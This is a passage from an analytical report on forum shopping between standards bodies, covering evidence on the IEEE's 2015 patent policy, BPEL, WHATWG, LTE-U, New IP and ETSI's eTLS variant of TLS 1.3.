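In 2018, Kirti Gupta and Georgios Effraimidis published one of the earliest studies of the policy's effects, covering Wi-Fi, Ethernet and related network standards. Gupta was an economist at Qualcomm, the policy's best-known opponent. By Madigan and Mossoff's account, the number of positive letters fell by 91% after the change, and negative letters reached a record in 2016. The average time for the first two rounds of comments on a draft rose from 233 to 332 days, and submissions proposing new standards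 fell by 16%.

The drop in positive letters is the clearest sign that patent owners objected to the terms, because signing a positive letter means accepting them, but it is poor evidence that they left. Firms may also have hurried to send letters before the new terms applied, which would exaggerate the drop. The comment rounds may have grown longer because later Wi-Fi drafts were more complicated. Bonani also points out that the study lacks a proper statistical test.

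IPlytics, a German company that sells data on patents and standards, reached the opposite conclusion in reports from 2017 and 2018. It found increases in the number of patents that firms declared essential, the number of declarations they made and the number of new standards documents the IEEE approved. Gupta and Effraimidis argued that an earlier count of submissions had included hundreds from projects with no patented contributions or little value. Counting different projects can therefore reverse the result.

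Running totals of declarations and documents can only go up, so the useful figure is how much firms added in each period. Bonani gives average totals per standard for 27 IEEE standards, and subtracting each total from the next gives the following additions:

| Added per standard | 2013–14 | 2015–16 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent owners making declarations | 36.2 | 36.0 | 15.9 |
| Declarations | 47.0 | 44.3 | 23.4 |
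| Patents declared essential | 827 | 850 | 431 |
| Standards documents | 62.8 | 75.4 | 34.8 |

In the two years after the change, firms declared about as many patents as in the two years before it, so a study ending in 2016 would have found no harm. The number of newly declared patents then fell by about half, but so did the number of new documents, and declarations per document show no steady trend. The drop may reflect a quieter period in standards work or incomplete records for the database's last years.

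These figures are consistent with the 91% drop in positive letters because a declaration can accompany a refusal to license on the IEEE's terms, and one general letter can cover any number of unnamed patents. Tim Pohlmann of IPlytics acknowledged that such blanket letters make patent counts less accurate.

### The fall in patent filings

Bonani looked at all the patents that firms filed in the technical classes relevant to IEEE standards, rather than relying on what firms chose to declare. For 2011 to 2018, she compared 61 firms that had declared essential patents to the IEEE with 509 firms in the same industries and countries that had not. The comparison firms were on average much smaller, so she gave more weight to those that most resembled the declaring firms. She also gave more weight to classes that contained a larger share of a standard's essential patents, because Wi-Fi shares many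 classes with mobile phone standards and an unweighted count would mostly pick up phone patents.

After the policy change, the declaring firms filed 40.4% fewer patents in these classes than they would have if they had followed the comparison group, or about 14 fewer a year for each firm-standard pair. Excluding 2013 and 2014, in case firms had reacted early, raised the estimate to 49.2%.

Much of the 40.4% comes from growth in the comparison group. With other factors held constant, Bonani's coefficients imply that filings by the comparison firms rose by about 39% while those of the declaring firms fell by about 17%. She notes that Chinese firms were entering these classes in large numbers shortly before the change and probably belong to the comparison group. She argues that her weighting corrects for this. If it does not, the Chinese firms' growth would make the policy look more harmful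 than it was.

The timing also allows for other causes. The gap between the groups opened in 2013, two years before the new policy. Bonani attributes the early start to firms that knew the policy was already being drafted. But US agencies also issued a statement on injunctions for essential patents in 2013, and the EU's highest court restricted such injunctions in 2015, in a dispute between Huawei and ZTE.

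To rule out such causes, she ran the same test on firms with essential patents for Bluetooth, which already required royalty-free licences, and found no significant effect. The test is weak because owners who cannot charge royalties have little to lose from rulings about injunctions, so they might not have reacted anyway. The estimate is also imprecise enough to be compatible with a fall of up to 38%. Her other checks are more reassuring, since she found no significant effect when she tested for imaginary policy changes in 2009 and 2010.

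#### The inferred shift to other bodies

Bonani suggests that the declaring firms redirected their work towards standards from other organisations. She bases this on the claims that their research spending and total patenting did not fall, and that standard-related patents remained a constant share of the total. Her results support the claim about research spending. However, her results table shows a statistically significant fall in total patenting of about 32% (a coefficient of −0.39), although her introduction reports no significant effect.

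She explains this as a side effect, because standard-related patents are part of the total. But they made up only about 38% of the declaring firms' patents, so a 40% fall in that part alone would reduce the total by roughly 15%. The firms' other patents must have fallen too. This rough calculation from averages suggests a general decline in patenting compared with other firms, which a shift between standards bodies would not produce.

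Firms could still have shifted their patenting within the shared classes, from those most important to the IEEE towards those most important to mobile phone standards. That would lower Bonani's weighted count without changing the overall share. This is conjecture, because her data do not identify which standards body a firm developed an invention for. Firms may also have kept inventing but patented fewer of their inventions, or stopped filing marginal patents used mainly for bargaining. Bonani acknowledges that a fall in such marginal patents could benefit society.

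#### Winners and losers

The effect was negative for firms from the 25th to the 75th percentile of patent portfolio size and positive at the 90th. The largest portfolios mostly belonged to firms that both own essential patents and sell products using the standard. These firms benefit from cheaper access to other firms' patents, and a bigger portfolio gives them more bargaining power when they trade licences. Firms with smaller portfolios more often depend on royalties.

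Her later version, *Standard-setting and the incentives to innovate* (2026), uses a different method and finds that the policy increased standard-related patenting overall, most strongly among firms whose technology was furthest from the standards. This fits the growth in the 2023 paper's comparison group. If the policy encouraged outsiders to patent more, it affected the comparison group too, and the 40.4% gap combines patent owners' losses with others' gains.

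Bonani wrote the 2023 paper at Tilburg University, where one of her two research centres had received money from Qualcomm for work on standards and competition. Nothing shows that Qualcomm paid for her study.

### Why the studies disagree

Bonani compared individual firms. She reports that Simcoe and Zhang instead compared whole technology classes year by year, using plain patent counts and choosing classes with patents declared essential to Wi-Fi. Both results can be correct if small patent owners patented less while large ones patented more.

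In an invented example, nine small firms each file 10 patents a year and one large firm files 200. After a rule change, each small firm files 6 and the large firm files 236. The class total is 290 in both years, so a study of classes finds no effect. A study that averages proportional changes across firms, as Bonani's does, finds a fall of about 36%, because it counts each small firm as much as the large one. Bonani found a similar pattern across portfolio sizes.

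The choice of comparison group could also explain why the results differ. Bonani compared patent owners with other firms in their industries, so growth among those other firms increases her estimate of the harm. A comparison between more and less patent-intensive areas of technology includes winners and losers in both groups. Simple patent counts also make an effect harder to find, because mobile phone patents can be numerous enough to hide a change in Wi-Fi patents.

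Participation has to be measured separately from letters and patents. In the same year, Qualcomm could send engineers to every Wi-Fi meeting, refuse to sign a letter and file fewer patents in the relevant classes, so studies of attendance, letters and patents would reach different results. Participation and the location of projects matter more for forum shopping than patent totals do, and Simcoe and Zhang's finding is the most direct evidence available on participation. It counts against a mass departure from either body, but it cannot rule out the loss of a few important projects.

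Qualcomm, which opposed the IEEE's policy, employed Gupta and funded a centre where Bonani worked. Unified Patents, whose members include firms that face patent claims, supported Simcoe and Zhang. Each study's main result suits the interests of the company linked to its authors, which is a reason to rely most on findings that hold across different measures. The studies agree that many patent owners disliked the IEEE's terms, and none traces a particular project from the IEEE to another body.

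### What would prove a move

Direct proof of forum shopping would start with a specific project rather than totals. A researcher would need a proposal or draft that a firm had presented to the IEEE or prepared for it, and a text on the same technical problem at another body after March 2015. The other body's rules would have to be less strict with patent holders about injunctions or royalties, and the researcher would need evidence that the firm chose that body because of the IEEE's policy.

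Meeting records could support such a case because they name the engineers who submit technical proposals and their employers. If the same engineers stopped submitting work at the IEEE and began submitting similar work elsewhere, that would be much stronger evidence than a fall in patents. If the rule change caused the move, objectors such as Ericsson and Qualcomm should have moved work after 2015 and supporters such as Apple and Intel should not have, whereas a general shift of interest towards mobile networks would have affected both groups. Patent records could also help if inventions that once led to declarations at the IEEE began to appear only in declarations to other bodies.

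The IEEE relaxed its 2015 terms in 2023, which makes it possible to test their effect in reverse. If the 2015 terms had driven projects away, some of the objectors' new work should have returned after the change, while the supporters' behaviour should have changed little. A recovery in positive letters alone would show only that patent owners preferred the new terms. The patent data in Bonani's 2023 paper end in 2018, too early for this test.

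## Web and telecom work taken to another body or a new one

Unlike the patent studies, histories of individual standards can trace a project from one body to another, because announcements, meeting records and participants' accounts often survive. Records are fullest for web standards, because web working groups hold most of their discussions in public.

### BPEL and the choice of OASIS

In the early 2000s, software companies wanted programs at different firms, known as web services, to carry out transactions over the internet. This required a common way to describe the steps, such as an order, a credit check and an invoice. Microsoft and IBM each had a language for this. In August 2002 they merged the two into the Business Process Execution Language (BPEL), with the software maker BEA Systems as a co-author.

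In January 2003 W3C created a working group on the same problem, which it called choreography. The *Web Services Choreography Working Group Charter* mentioned several rival languages and said the group would consider BPEL if its owners made it available. Two Microsoft researchers attended the first meeting on 13 and 14 March. By the following Monday Microsoft had told the group's co-chairman that it was pulling out, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft’s Exit from W3C Group Stirs Dissent*. In April Microsoft, IBM and BEA took BPEL to OASIS, with SAP and Siebel as new co-authors.

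Patent policy was an obvious possible reason for Microsoft's withdrawal. Two days after Microsoft withdrew, W3C opened the last round of comments on its royalty-free policy (*World Wide Web Consortium Issues Draft of Patent Policy*, 2003). Later that month, *IBM, Microsoft Shun W3C* (Network Computing, 2003) reported a view that the two companies were avoiding the choreography group because they could not charge for technology in W3C standards. Rosen (2005) made a similar accusation in *A Call to Action in OASIS*, an open letter whose signatories included Richard Stallman and Lawrence Lessig. The letter claimed that some W3C members had moved their efforts to OASIS because they opposed software freedom, but it did not name IBM, Microsoft or BPEL.

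The dates support this accusation less than they seem to. The choreography group had been royalty-free from the start, under an interim W3C practice of January 2002, so the policy review in March changed nothing for its members. The charter stated these terms and anyone who joined had to agree to it, so if Microsoft left over patents, it was objecting to terms it could have read months earlier.

The sponsors also promised free licences at OASIS, though one interim version of the text omitted them. Cover Pages (2003), a news site on document standards, compared three versions. In the draft of 20 March, BEA, IBM and Microsoft offered to license certain patents without charge. The version of 31 March added SAP and Siebel but granted no licence. The version of 5 May restored the free licence, from all five companies. ARN's *Microsoft exits Web services group* reported that when Microsoft left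 W3C, IBM and BEA had already committed to royalty-free terms and Microsoft had not. Microsoft may therefore have been undecided about royalties in March, or the five companies' lawyers may have needed time to agree on the wording.

The promise was weaker than W3C's rule. It covered only patents that the five companies "deem necessary" to use BPEL, so they decided which ones to include. It did not bind other members of the OASIS committee, who could still have asked for fees. OASIS required less of patent holders than W3C did, but the sponsors voluntarily gave up most of the extra freedom this allowed them.

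Customers are the most likely reason for that. Ted Schadler, a Forrester Research analyst quoted in the OASIS (2003) announcement, said the co-authors saw adoption as their biggest hurdle and offered free licences so that any software company could use BPEL. Lerner and Tirole's model describes this kind of concession to users.

Control over the text explains the move better than royalties do. In InternetNews' *Business Process Spec Handed Off to OASIS, Not W3C*, Steven VanRoekel, Microsoft's director of web services, said that BPEL was mature while the W3C group was starting from a "blank slate". BPEL would have been one candidate among several at W3C, but the founding document of the new OASIS committee required it to continue BPEL's approach, and the committee's two chairs came from IBM and Microsoft. W3C's spokeswoman, Janet Daly, complained that the document looked impossible to modify.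 Don Deutsch of Oracle had already accused Microsoft and IBM of wanting to look open "while refusing to share control of the specification".

VanRoekel's other reason was that OASIS usually handled complex protocols and W3C the simpler ones beneath them. Updegrove (2003), who disclosed that he was OASIS's lawyer, made a similar case in *Who Should Set the Standards for Web Services?* and argued that competition keeps standards bodies responsive. But W3C's own staff also saw a difference between the projects, and a W3C presentation that spring described BPEL as the "executable side" of the problem. A BPEL program specifies what one company's computers do at each step, whereas a choreography describes the exchange between companies from the outside. The two overlapped because BPEL could describe exchanges too. Oracle, BEA, SAP and Sun planned to work on both.

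BPEL therefore meets the four conditions only in part. W3C had tightened its patent rules and OASIS required less, but nearly all the evidence that patents were a motive for choosing OASIS comes from critics, and the sponsors gave up their royalties anyway. There is better evidence that control was a motive, but W3C had not tightened its rules there, since it had always let members put forward rival proposals.

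The sponsors got the text they wanted when OASIS members approved BPEL 2.0 in April 2007, nearly four years after the committee first met. By then, products from Oracle and IBM and two open-source programs could run it, while Microsoft supported it mostly as an add-on (InfoQ, 2007). The W3C group had planned to finish in June 2004 but closed in July 2009 without a final standard. Its *Web Services Choreography Description Language, Version 1.0* (2005) reached only the stage at which W3C invites companies to try a specification out. Stephen O'Grady, an analyst at the research firm Redmonk, had predicted in 2003 that a web services standard would struggle without IBM and Microsoft.

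#### An earlier refusal at the IETF

A less famous project in the same field met a clearer refusal. *The Ecology of Standards Processes* (Nickerson and zur Muehlen, 2006) traces the work on choreography and related standards across nine organisations and twelve years. In 1998 members of the Workflow Management Coalition, a small industry group, asked the IETF to take on a protocol called SWAP, which would let office workflow systems exchange tasks.

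The IETF allows two informal sessions to test whether a topic has enough support for a working group. At the second session on SWAP, Keith Moore, representing the IETF's leadership, polled the attendees. Very few wanted to work on SWAP, slightly more wanted to do something else, and a larger minority had come to prevent a group from forming. Moore said the rules allowed no more sessions, and the proposal went no further there. IETF veterans had objected that its backers had a marketing story but no clear technical problem. Moore also disliked building on texts from industry groups, which in his experience often produced "large amounts of garbage".

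The Coalition continued the work itself, and a descendant of SWAP reached an OASIS committee about five years later. Keith Swenson, one of the engineers involved, explained in 2003 that anyone could start a committee at OASIS, whereas W3C required a lengthy review. The IETF's refusal, the related work elsewhere and the easier start at OASIS are consistent with forum shopping. The motive is uncertain, though, because Swenson was comparing OASIS with W3C, not the IETF, and the long interval leaves room for other reasons. Finding a venue also brought little success. Nickerson and zur Muehlen concluded in 2006 that companies still had no agreed standards for coordinating business over the internet.

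### WHATWG and the control of HTML

In 2004 W3C wanted to replace HTML, the language of web pages, with a stricter version called XHTML. Browsers display an HTML page even if it contains mistakes, but a browser that follows the XHTML rules stops at the first error. The change would have made pages easier for software to process, but authors would have had to rewrite much of the web.

In June 2004 W3C held a workshop in San Jose on the future of web applications. Two browser makers, Opera and Mozilla, proposed to extend HTML gradually so that existing pages would keep working. About 60 people attended. In straw polls recorded by W3C (2004), participants voted 19 to 0 for a specification combining W3C's newer formats for mobile phones, 11 to 8 against extending HTML and the related programming interfaces, and 14 to 8 against a narrower version of the extension idea. The polls were not binding,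 but W3C said it did not intend to put any resources into the extensions.

Ian Hickson of Opera wrote afterwards that every browser maker at the meeting favoured some version of the proposal, but that other members easily outnumbered them. W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions* includes his account and one by Brendan Eich of Mozilla, who called a new web built on XHTML and its companion formats a dream. Hickson wondered whether the browser makers should do the work themselves and submit it to a standards body later. Two days after the workshop, he and others from Opera and Mozilla founded the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), according to The History of the Web's *When Standards Divide*.

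Browsers implemented WHATWG's work but not XHTML's successor. In 2007 W3C adopted WHATWG's text as the basis for its own HTML5, which it published as a finished standard in 2014. By then the two organisations had diverged again. WHATWG continuously updated a single text, while W3C froze numbered versions, so for years web developers had two documents, both presented as the HTML standard.

#### Why the browser makers won

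A web standard has an effect only when browsers follow it. Web developers test their pages in browsers, and if the browsers and the official text disagree, a page that follows the text may not work. W3C's members could outvote the browser makers on the text of a standard, but could not force them to implement it.

WHATWG built this dependence into its procedure. An editor decides whether to include a feature by judging whether several browser makers will support it. Anyone who thinks the standard is wrong must show that it does not match how browsers work now or will soon work. The standard therefore stays close to how browsers behave, which gives developers a reason to prefer it.

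Microsoft was the main browser-engine maker missing from WHATWG. WHATWG's *Further working mode changes* acknowledged in December 2017 that the group had only partly met its goals without all the makers of browser engines, the core software that turns code into a visible page. The group had also had no formal governance or patent policy for thirteen years. Lawyers and engineers from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla spent a year writing both. Contributors now had to promise royalty-free patent licences, and the four companies formed a steering group to settle disputes. Anyone could still contribute without paying a fee, but another company could join the steering group only if its browser engine gained significant use.

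W3C then lost its remaining ability to act separately from WHATWG. In 2018 it moved towards publishing its own version 4.1 of the Document Object Model (DOM), the interface that lets programs read and change a web page. Lifehacker Australia reported that representatives of all four companies objected. In May 2019 W3C and WHATWG signed an agreement under which HTML and DOM "shall be developed principally in the WHATWG". W3C gave up its planned HTML 5.3 and DOM 4.1 and agreed to endorse snapshots of WHATWG's documents instead (W3C, 2019). An update extended the arrangement to further specifications (W3C, 2021).

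W3C kept some influence. Its members can raise objections, which go first to WHATWG's editors and steering group and eventually to W3C's director. W3C can withhold its endorsement or, if talks fail, publish a different version. But WHATWG may then end the agreement, and W3C would again have a text that browsers ignored, as it did in 2018.

The founding of WHATWG meets the four conditions best of the web cases. W3C refused the work, it began elsewhere within days, the new group did not need the approval of W3C's wider membership, and the founders said why they left. Hickson complained that no web specification had ever been detailed enough and wanted to write more exact ones, so the founders were not looking for lower technical requirements. WHATWG's patent requirements were weaker than W3C's for thirteen years, after which it also required free licences. The move let the browser makers escape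 a vote they kept losing, and it produced the standard that people used.

### The LTE-U Forum

Browser makers could act alone because they did not need anyone else's permission to release their products. Makers of radio equipment have less freedom because their equipment can interfere with other people's devices and governments have to approve what they sell.

Mobile operators pay for exclusive use of most of their radio frequencies, while Wi-Fi uses unlicensed frequencies that are open to any approved device. In 2014 the US operator Verizon formed the LTE-U Forum with Alcatel-Lucent, Ericsson, Qualcomm and Samsung to write specifications for sending 4G (LTE) signals over the 5 GHz band that Wi-Fi uses. Operators could then add capacity without buying more spectrum. Such work is usually done in 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks.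 3GPP began studying its own version, Licensed Assisted Access (LAA), the same year.

#### Listen before talk

A Wi-Fi device checks whether the channel is free before it transmits. If it detects another signal, it waits for a random interval and tries again. Engineers call this "listen before talk". An ordinary LTE base station does not need this, because it controls its own frequencies and schedules when each phone transmits.

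European and Japanese rules required listen before talk in the relevant parts of the band, while US rules did not. 3GPP wanted one design for the whole world, so LAA had to include listen before talk. Under the Forum's design, a station measured how busy a channel was over a longer period, then switched LTE on and off in a repeating cycle. The station might transmit for half of each cycle if one Wi-Fi network was using the channel, or a third if there were two. The Forum's design required few changes to existing LTE specifications, so equipment could reach the market sooner in countries that allowed it.

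Wi-Fi supporters had two main objections. First, the "on" part of LTE-U's cycle could begin while a Wi-Fi device was transmitting, and the data would have to be sent again. Second, Wi-Fi devices typically give way to other Wi-Fi signals at −82 dBm, but to other kinds of signal only at −62 dBm, which is 100 times stronger. An LTE-U signal between those two levels could be strong enough to disrupt a Wi-Fi link but too weak to make the Wi-Fi devices wait.

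#### The coexistence tests

Both sides ran tests, and each side's results favored its own interests. Qualcomm found that an LTE-U station disturbed a Wi-Fi network no more than a second Wi-Fi network would. Google and CableLabs, the cable industry's research laboratory, found that LTE-U seriously slowed Wi-Fi. Cable companies ran many Wi-Fi hotspots and competed with mobile operators, while Qualcomm sold LTE chips. The tests also used different signal strengths and cycle lengths, and a study that placed the devices close together would miss the detection problem.

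The Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade association that certifies Wi-Fi products, published a common test plan in September 2016. Testers first measured how a Wi-Fi network performed beside another Wi-Fi network, then replaced the neighbour with an LTE-U station and checked whether the first network did worse. The comparison is sensible because Wi-Fi networks also slow each other down, but the outcome depends on the distances and traffic levels in the plan. Qualcomm, which had taken part in the discussions, criticised the final version as unfair to LTE-U.

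The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States, approved the first LTE-U base stations, from Ericsson and Nokia, in February 2017. The FCC said it understood that they had passed the coexistence tests, but that it did not require the tests or have the results in its records. The test plan had some practical effect because the industry had agreed to use it, but outsiders could not check the results through the FCC.

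T-Mobile switched on LTE-U in parts of six US cities in 2017, but it did not spread much further. AT&T chose LAA, Verizon and T-Mobile later moved to it, and 3GPP's later 5G design for unlicensed frequencies, like LAA, listens before transmitting. LTE-U offered equipment makers a smaller market because it worked in the United States but not in Europe or Japan, and it lost its main advantage, an earlier start, once LAA products arrived.

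LTE-U comes close to meeting the four conditions. Similar work appeared outside 3GPP, and the LTE-U Forum did not require listen before talk. But the Forum and 3GPP started this work within months of each other, so the Forum's founders were anticipating a requirement more than reacting to one. They gave speed as their reason, and they gained it by skipping listen before talk, which makes the two motives hard to separate. Ericsson, Qualcomm and the others also stayed in 3GPP and helped write LAA, using the Forum to sell products in the meantime.

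### New IP at the ITU

The Internet Protocol (IP) defines the addresses and packet format used to send data across the internet. The IETF maintains IP and the protocols directly above it, according to Contreras's *A Tale of Two Layers*. In September 2019, Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked the ITU to start work on a replacement they called New IP.

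Companies can join the standards arm of the ITU, a United Nations agency, and submit proposals, but only governments have a formal vote. The IETF has no members and takes no votes. Its participants look for "rough consensus". Nickerson and zur Muehlen describe an IETF rule that a draft standard could advance only once two independent implementations existed. A proposal that was still mostly a plan would therefore face weaker technical requirements at the ITU, and one with the support of many governments would have a better chance there.

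Huawei argued that the existing protocol could not serve future uses such as holographic calls and remote control of machines. Today's internet delivers packets on a best-effort basis, with no guarantee of when they will arrive. New IP packets could carry instructions for how the network should handle them, including a deadline. Addresses could vary in length, so a simple sensor could use a short one and different kinds of network, such as satellite systems, could connect more easily.

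The IETF's leaders replied in March 2020 that they saw no evidence that the existing protocols could not be developed to meet these needs. The IETF already had a working group on guaranteed delivery times. Its leaders also warned that a second set of protocols would duplicate work and make networks less compatible. Other critics worried about political control. The *Financial Times* brought the proposal to wide attention that month with a report that New IP could make it easier for state-run network operators to monitor users or cut them off. Huawei said the design was purely technical. The published material was too general to settle the question, because an operator's powers would depend on details that nobody had yet specified.

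The United States, several European governments and the European bodies that coordinate telecom policy opposed the plan. The ITU's study groups did not agree to take it up in 2020, and the assembly that sets the ITU's standards programme did not adopt it in March 2022. Huawei pursued some related ideas as extensions of the current version of IP, including at ETSI and the IETF, where they had to fit the existing internet.

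New IP is often described as forum shopping, and in the ordinary sense it was, since its sponsors chose a venue where governments, including their own, had more power. It does not meet the first of the four conditions, because the IETF had not tightened its rules or rejected New IP before the sponsors went to the ITU. The proposal failed. Government votes could have given the design official status, but network operators and equipment makers worldwide would still have had to replace working software.

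### Consortia and formal bodies side by side

These disputes are famous because they were unusual. Economists who count memberships and technical contributions mostly find that firms use industry groups alongside the main standards body. The best-known example is Aija Leiponen's 2008 study of mobile telecom standards, *Competing Through Cooperation*, which followed companies in 3GPP and found that those with more connections to their peers through outside consortia contributed more to new 3GPP specifications. They would have had little reason to contribute more if they wanted to leave 3GPP.

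A practical explanation for the result is that engineers in a consortium can try out an idea, find its weaknesses and collect allies before they present it to a larger committee. But a firm that cares a great deal about mobile standards will probably both join more consortia and submit more proposals to 3GPP, so part of the association may reflect the firm's interest rather than help from its allies.

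Consortia also differ in whether they develop standards or promote finished ones, for example by certifying products. Baron, Li and Nasirov (2019), in *Why Do R&D-Intensive Firms Participate in Standards Organizations?*, compared the two types by combining records of the world's largest corporate research spenders with the membership lists of 191 organisations. When research spending rose, firms with strong patents joined more of the bodies that develop standards, while firms with a strong position in product markets joined more of those that promote them. A phone maker that joins a group promoting a 3GPP standard is not looking for a substitute for 3GPP, because the group depends on 3GPP to produce that standard.

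The same study found that after some countries lowered taxes on income from patents, firms with heavy research spending took part in more standards organisations. This suggests that the value of patents influences where firms send their engineers, as the forum shopping theory assumes, but it does not show that firms left one body for another. Baron's research centre had received money from Qualcomm, which has an interest in the finding that strong patents encourage firms to take part.

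Nickerson and zur Muehlen counted people as well as firms, and identified 505 participants in 63 meetings on web services. Of these, 305 attended only one meeting and 33 attended ten or more. Six of the ten most frequent attenders held office in a standards body and tended to stay with it. The other four led technical groups and were more likely to carry their ideas from one body to another. A few committed engineers can therefore move a project to another body even if their employers' memberships do not change.

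They also found three independent groups that formed around a single idea, including the companies that wrote BPEL. All three eventually took their work to an established organisation to gain its endorsement. The LTE-U Forum is an exception, as its specifications competed with 3GPP's and then fell out of use.

Counts of this kind can miss a change in who makes the decisions. Since 2019, the four browser companies have made the final decisions on what WHATWG's text contains, and W3C can endorse it or decline. Because WHATWG sends its documents to W3C for endorsement, a researcher tracing texts between organisations would still record HTML as an industry group's contribution to an established standards body.

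## Security features refused by one body and published by another

A security requirement is a closer precedent for an AI safety requirement than royalties or the format of web pages, which mostly affect the companies involved in a dispute. It also protects people who have no part in writing the standard, such as a bank's customers. The best-documented dispute over a security requirement concerns Transport Layer Security (TLS), the IETF protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The IETF removed a feature that banks used to read their own encrypted traffic and declined to restore it. ETSI then published a variant of TLS that let banks keep reading it.

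### How TLS encrypts a connection

Before a browser and a server can encrypt anything, they need a shared key that nobody else on the network can learn. In TLS 1.3 they normally create it with Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Each side picks a random private number, computes a public number from it and sends only the public one. Each then combines its own private number with the other side's public number, and both get the same secret.

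Suppose each public number is 5 raised to the power of the private number, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. A browser with the private number 3 sends 10, and a server with the private number 4 sends 4. The browser raises the server's 4 to the power of 3, the server raises the browser's 10 to the power of 4, and both get a remainder of 18. An eavesdropper sees the 10 and the 4 but neither private number. Real connections use numbers so large that working backwards is impractical. The server also proves its identity with a certificate and a separate long-term key.

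In normal use of TLS 1.3, both sides choose new private numbers for each connection and then discard them, so someone who records the traffic and later steals the server's long-term key still cannot read the recorded traffic. Engineers call this property forward secrecy.

Earlier versions of TLS made forward secrecy optional and allowed RSA key exchange, in which the browser picks a secret and sends it to the server, encrypted with the server's long-term public key. Anyone who obtains the matching private key can decrypt every such connection they have recorded. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, blames this weakness on government pressure against strong encryption, doubts about patents and the slow processors of the early 2000s.

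The IETF decided to allow only key exchange methods with forward secrecy in TLS 1.3. Four years before the new version appeared, Salowey (2014) announced in *Confirming Consensus on removing RSA key Transport from TLS 1.3* that the working group had agreed to drop RSA key exchange. TLS 1.3 also dropped static Diffie–Hellman, in which a server reuses the same private number for many connections.

### Why banks wanted to decrypt their own traffic

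Banks and other large firms encrypt traffic inside their data centres as well as on the internet. Many send a copy of every packet to monitoring devices that hold the servers' private keys and can decrypt the copies without slowing the original traffic. With forward secrecy, the servers' long-term keys cannot decrypt the copies.

In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, which represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies, asked the IETF to delay TLS 1.3 until it had a solution for members that relied on decryption. They used it to detect intruders, fraud and leaks of confidential data, and to trace failed transactions through several layers of equipment. The law also required them to keep certain employees' messages in readable form for investigators. Kennedy added in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* (2016) that a bank could fire an employee who evaded these controls but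 would still be liable for the missing record.

Kennedy considered the alternatives inadequate:

- Servers could hand over the keys for each connection, but a busy server has a huge number of connections and nobody knows in advance which will matter.
- Devices in the path of the traffic could decrypt and re-encrypt it, but each would add delay and another possible point of failure.
- Software on every computer could do the monitoring, but an employee under supervision might disable it.

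Critics had reasonable answers to some of this. A firm that stores whole encrypted sessions can also store a few dozen bytes of keys for each one. EFF argued that a firm in control of its servers could log what it needed there and leave out passwords. The operators replied that programmers cannot predict every fault they would need to log. This argument is strong when applied to troubleshooting but weaker when applied to keeping employees' messages, since a firm knows in advance which messages it must keep.

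Avoiding cost was also a motive. Salz (2018), in *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, described avoiding expensive changes to existing monitoring equipment as an "only-semi-stated goal". But Kennedy's first message had said openly that firms would need to replace or redesign their monitoring products at significant cost.

The request came late. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016) opposed it, noting that the group was on its fifteenth draft and had removed RSA about a dozen drafts earlier. Rich Salz of the network company Akamai pointed out in the same thread that anyone could take part by joining a mailing list, but a bank's network staff would have had to follow a specialised engineering debate for years to notice that it affected them.

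### Two proposals at the IETF

*Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green, Droms and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a server could keep one private number for many connections and give a copy to the monitoring devices. In the numerical example, a device that knows the server's private number is 4 needs only the next browser's public number, say 17, which it can read from the traffic. It raises 17 to the power of 4, gets a remainder of 8 and has the same secret as the browser and the server. The browser follows its usual steps and needs no new software, so its user gets no warning that a third party can read the connection.

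The proposal was for use inside a firm's own network, while connections across the internet would use ordinary TLS 1.3. Green and colleagues acknowledged that it was a "deliberate weakening of some security properties", since anyone who stole the static number could decrypt earlier traffic too. They argued in slides for an IETF (2017) meeting in Prague that a standard method would reduce harm, because they expected firms without one to reject TLS 1.3, make dramatic changes to their servers or adopt something worse.

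Opponents doubted that the weaker method would stay inside data centres. EFF warned that public websites might also use it, deliberately or by accident, and expose billions of people's data. At the Prague meeting the chairs asked participants to hum for or against working on the problem, a customary way of judging support at the IETF. Housley (2017), one of the proposal's co-authors, reported that the room was evenly split.

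Housley and Droms (2018), in *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter*, tried to meet the main objection by requiring consent from the client, the side that starts the connection (a browser, for example). The client would first signal that it accepted monitoring. The server would then encrypt the connection's secrets so that the monitoring devices could decrypt them, and attach them to its reply. Without the client's signal, the server could not share the secrets this way. Housley and Droms listed the lack of such consent as a flaw of the static-key method.

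At the London meeting that month, opponents still objected that a client that consented would not know who received the secrets, that governments could demand copies, and that nobody had analysed the extension as thoroughly as TLS 1.3 itself (IETF, 2018). Kathleen Moriarty, a security director at the IETF, asked whether the design could be limited to connections between servers inside a data centre. The proponents said no, because some firms had clients elsewhere, such as the payment terminals they had mentioned earlier. This made it harder to present the proposal as purely internal. The meeting ended without a consensus to adopt it.

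### ETSI publishes a version without consent

ETSI was already working on devices that inspect encrypted traffic before the IETF's refusals. On 19 July 2017, the day of the Prague discussion, Moriarty and Rescorla objected to an ETSI project on a different technique, multi-context TLS, in *IETF Security Area Director Concerns with McTLS* (2017). But EFF reports that BITS took the static-key proposal to ETSI after the IETF declined it. ETSI's text also supports the need for monitoring by citing Fenter's *Why Enterprises Need Out-of-Band TLS Decryption* (2018), which data-centre operators had submitted to the IETF in March 2018.

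In October 2018 ETSI published the variant as "eTLS", short for enterprise TLS. According to ETSI's *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2018), it uses the same messages as TLS 1.3, but the server uses a static key, which it might change daily or weekly, and its certificate contains a notice describing who may hold a copy of the key. The notice improved on the 2017 proposal, but ordinary clients ignore it, and an annex let servers omit it in "limited but essential circumstances". ETSI classed the method as "1-sided", meaning a client can refuse monitoring only by ending the connection.

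ETSI argued that without such a variant, firms might block TLS 1.3 and push users to older, less secure protocols. Its press release (ETSI, 2018) described eTLS as "created by industry, for industry". Farrell (2018), a computer scientist who had argued against the London proposal, accused ETSI of adopting ideas the IETF had rejected as insecure. He thought ETSI could easily be captured, meaning controlled by the interests it serves.

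This case meets all four conditions for forum shopping. The IETF removed static keys and declined to restore the access they gave. ETSI, which required neither forward secrecy nor the client's consent, then published nearly the same mechanism as the 2017 proposal. ETSI's text gives the removal of static keys as the reason for the variant. The operators had a genuine need, but forum shopping can occur without bad faith.

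### The dispute over the name

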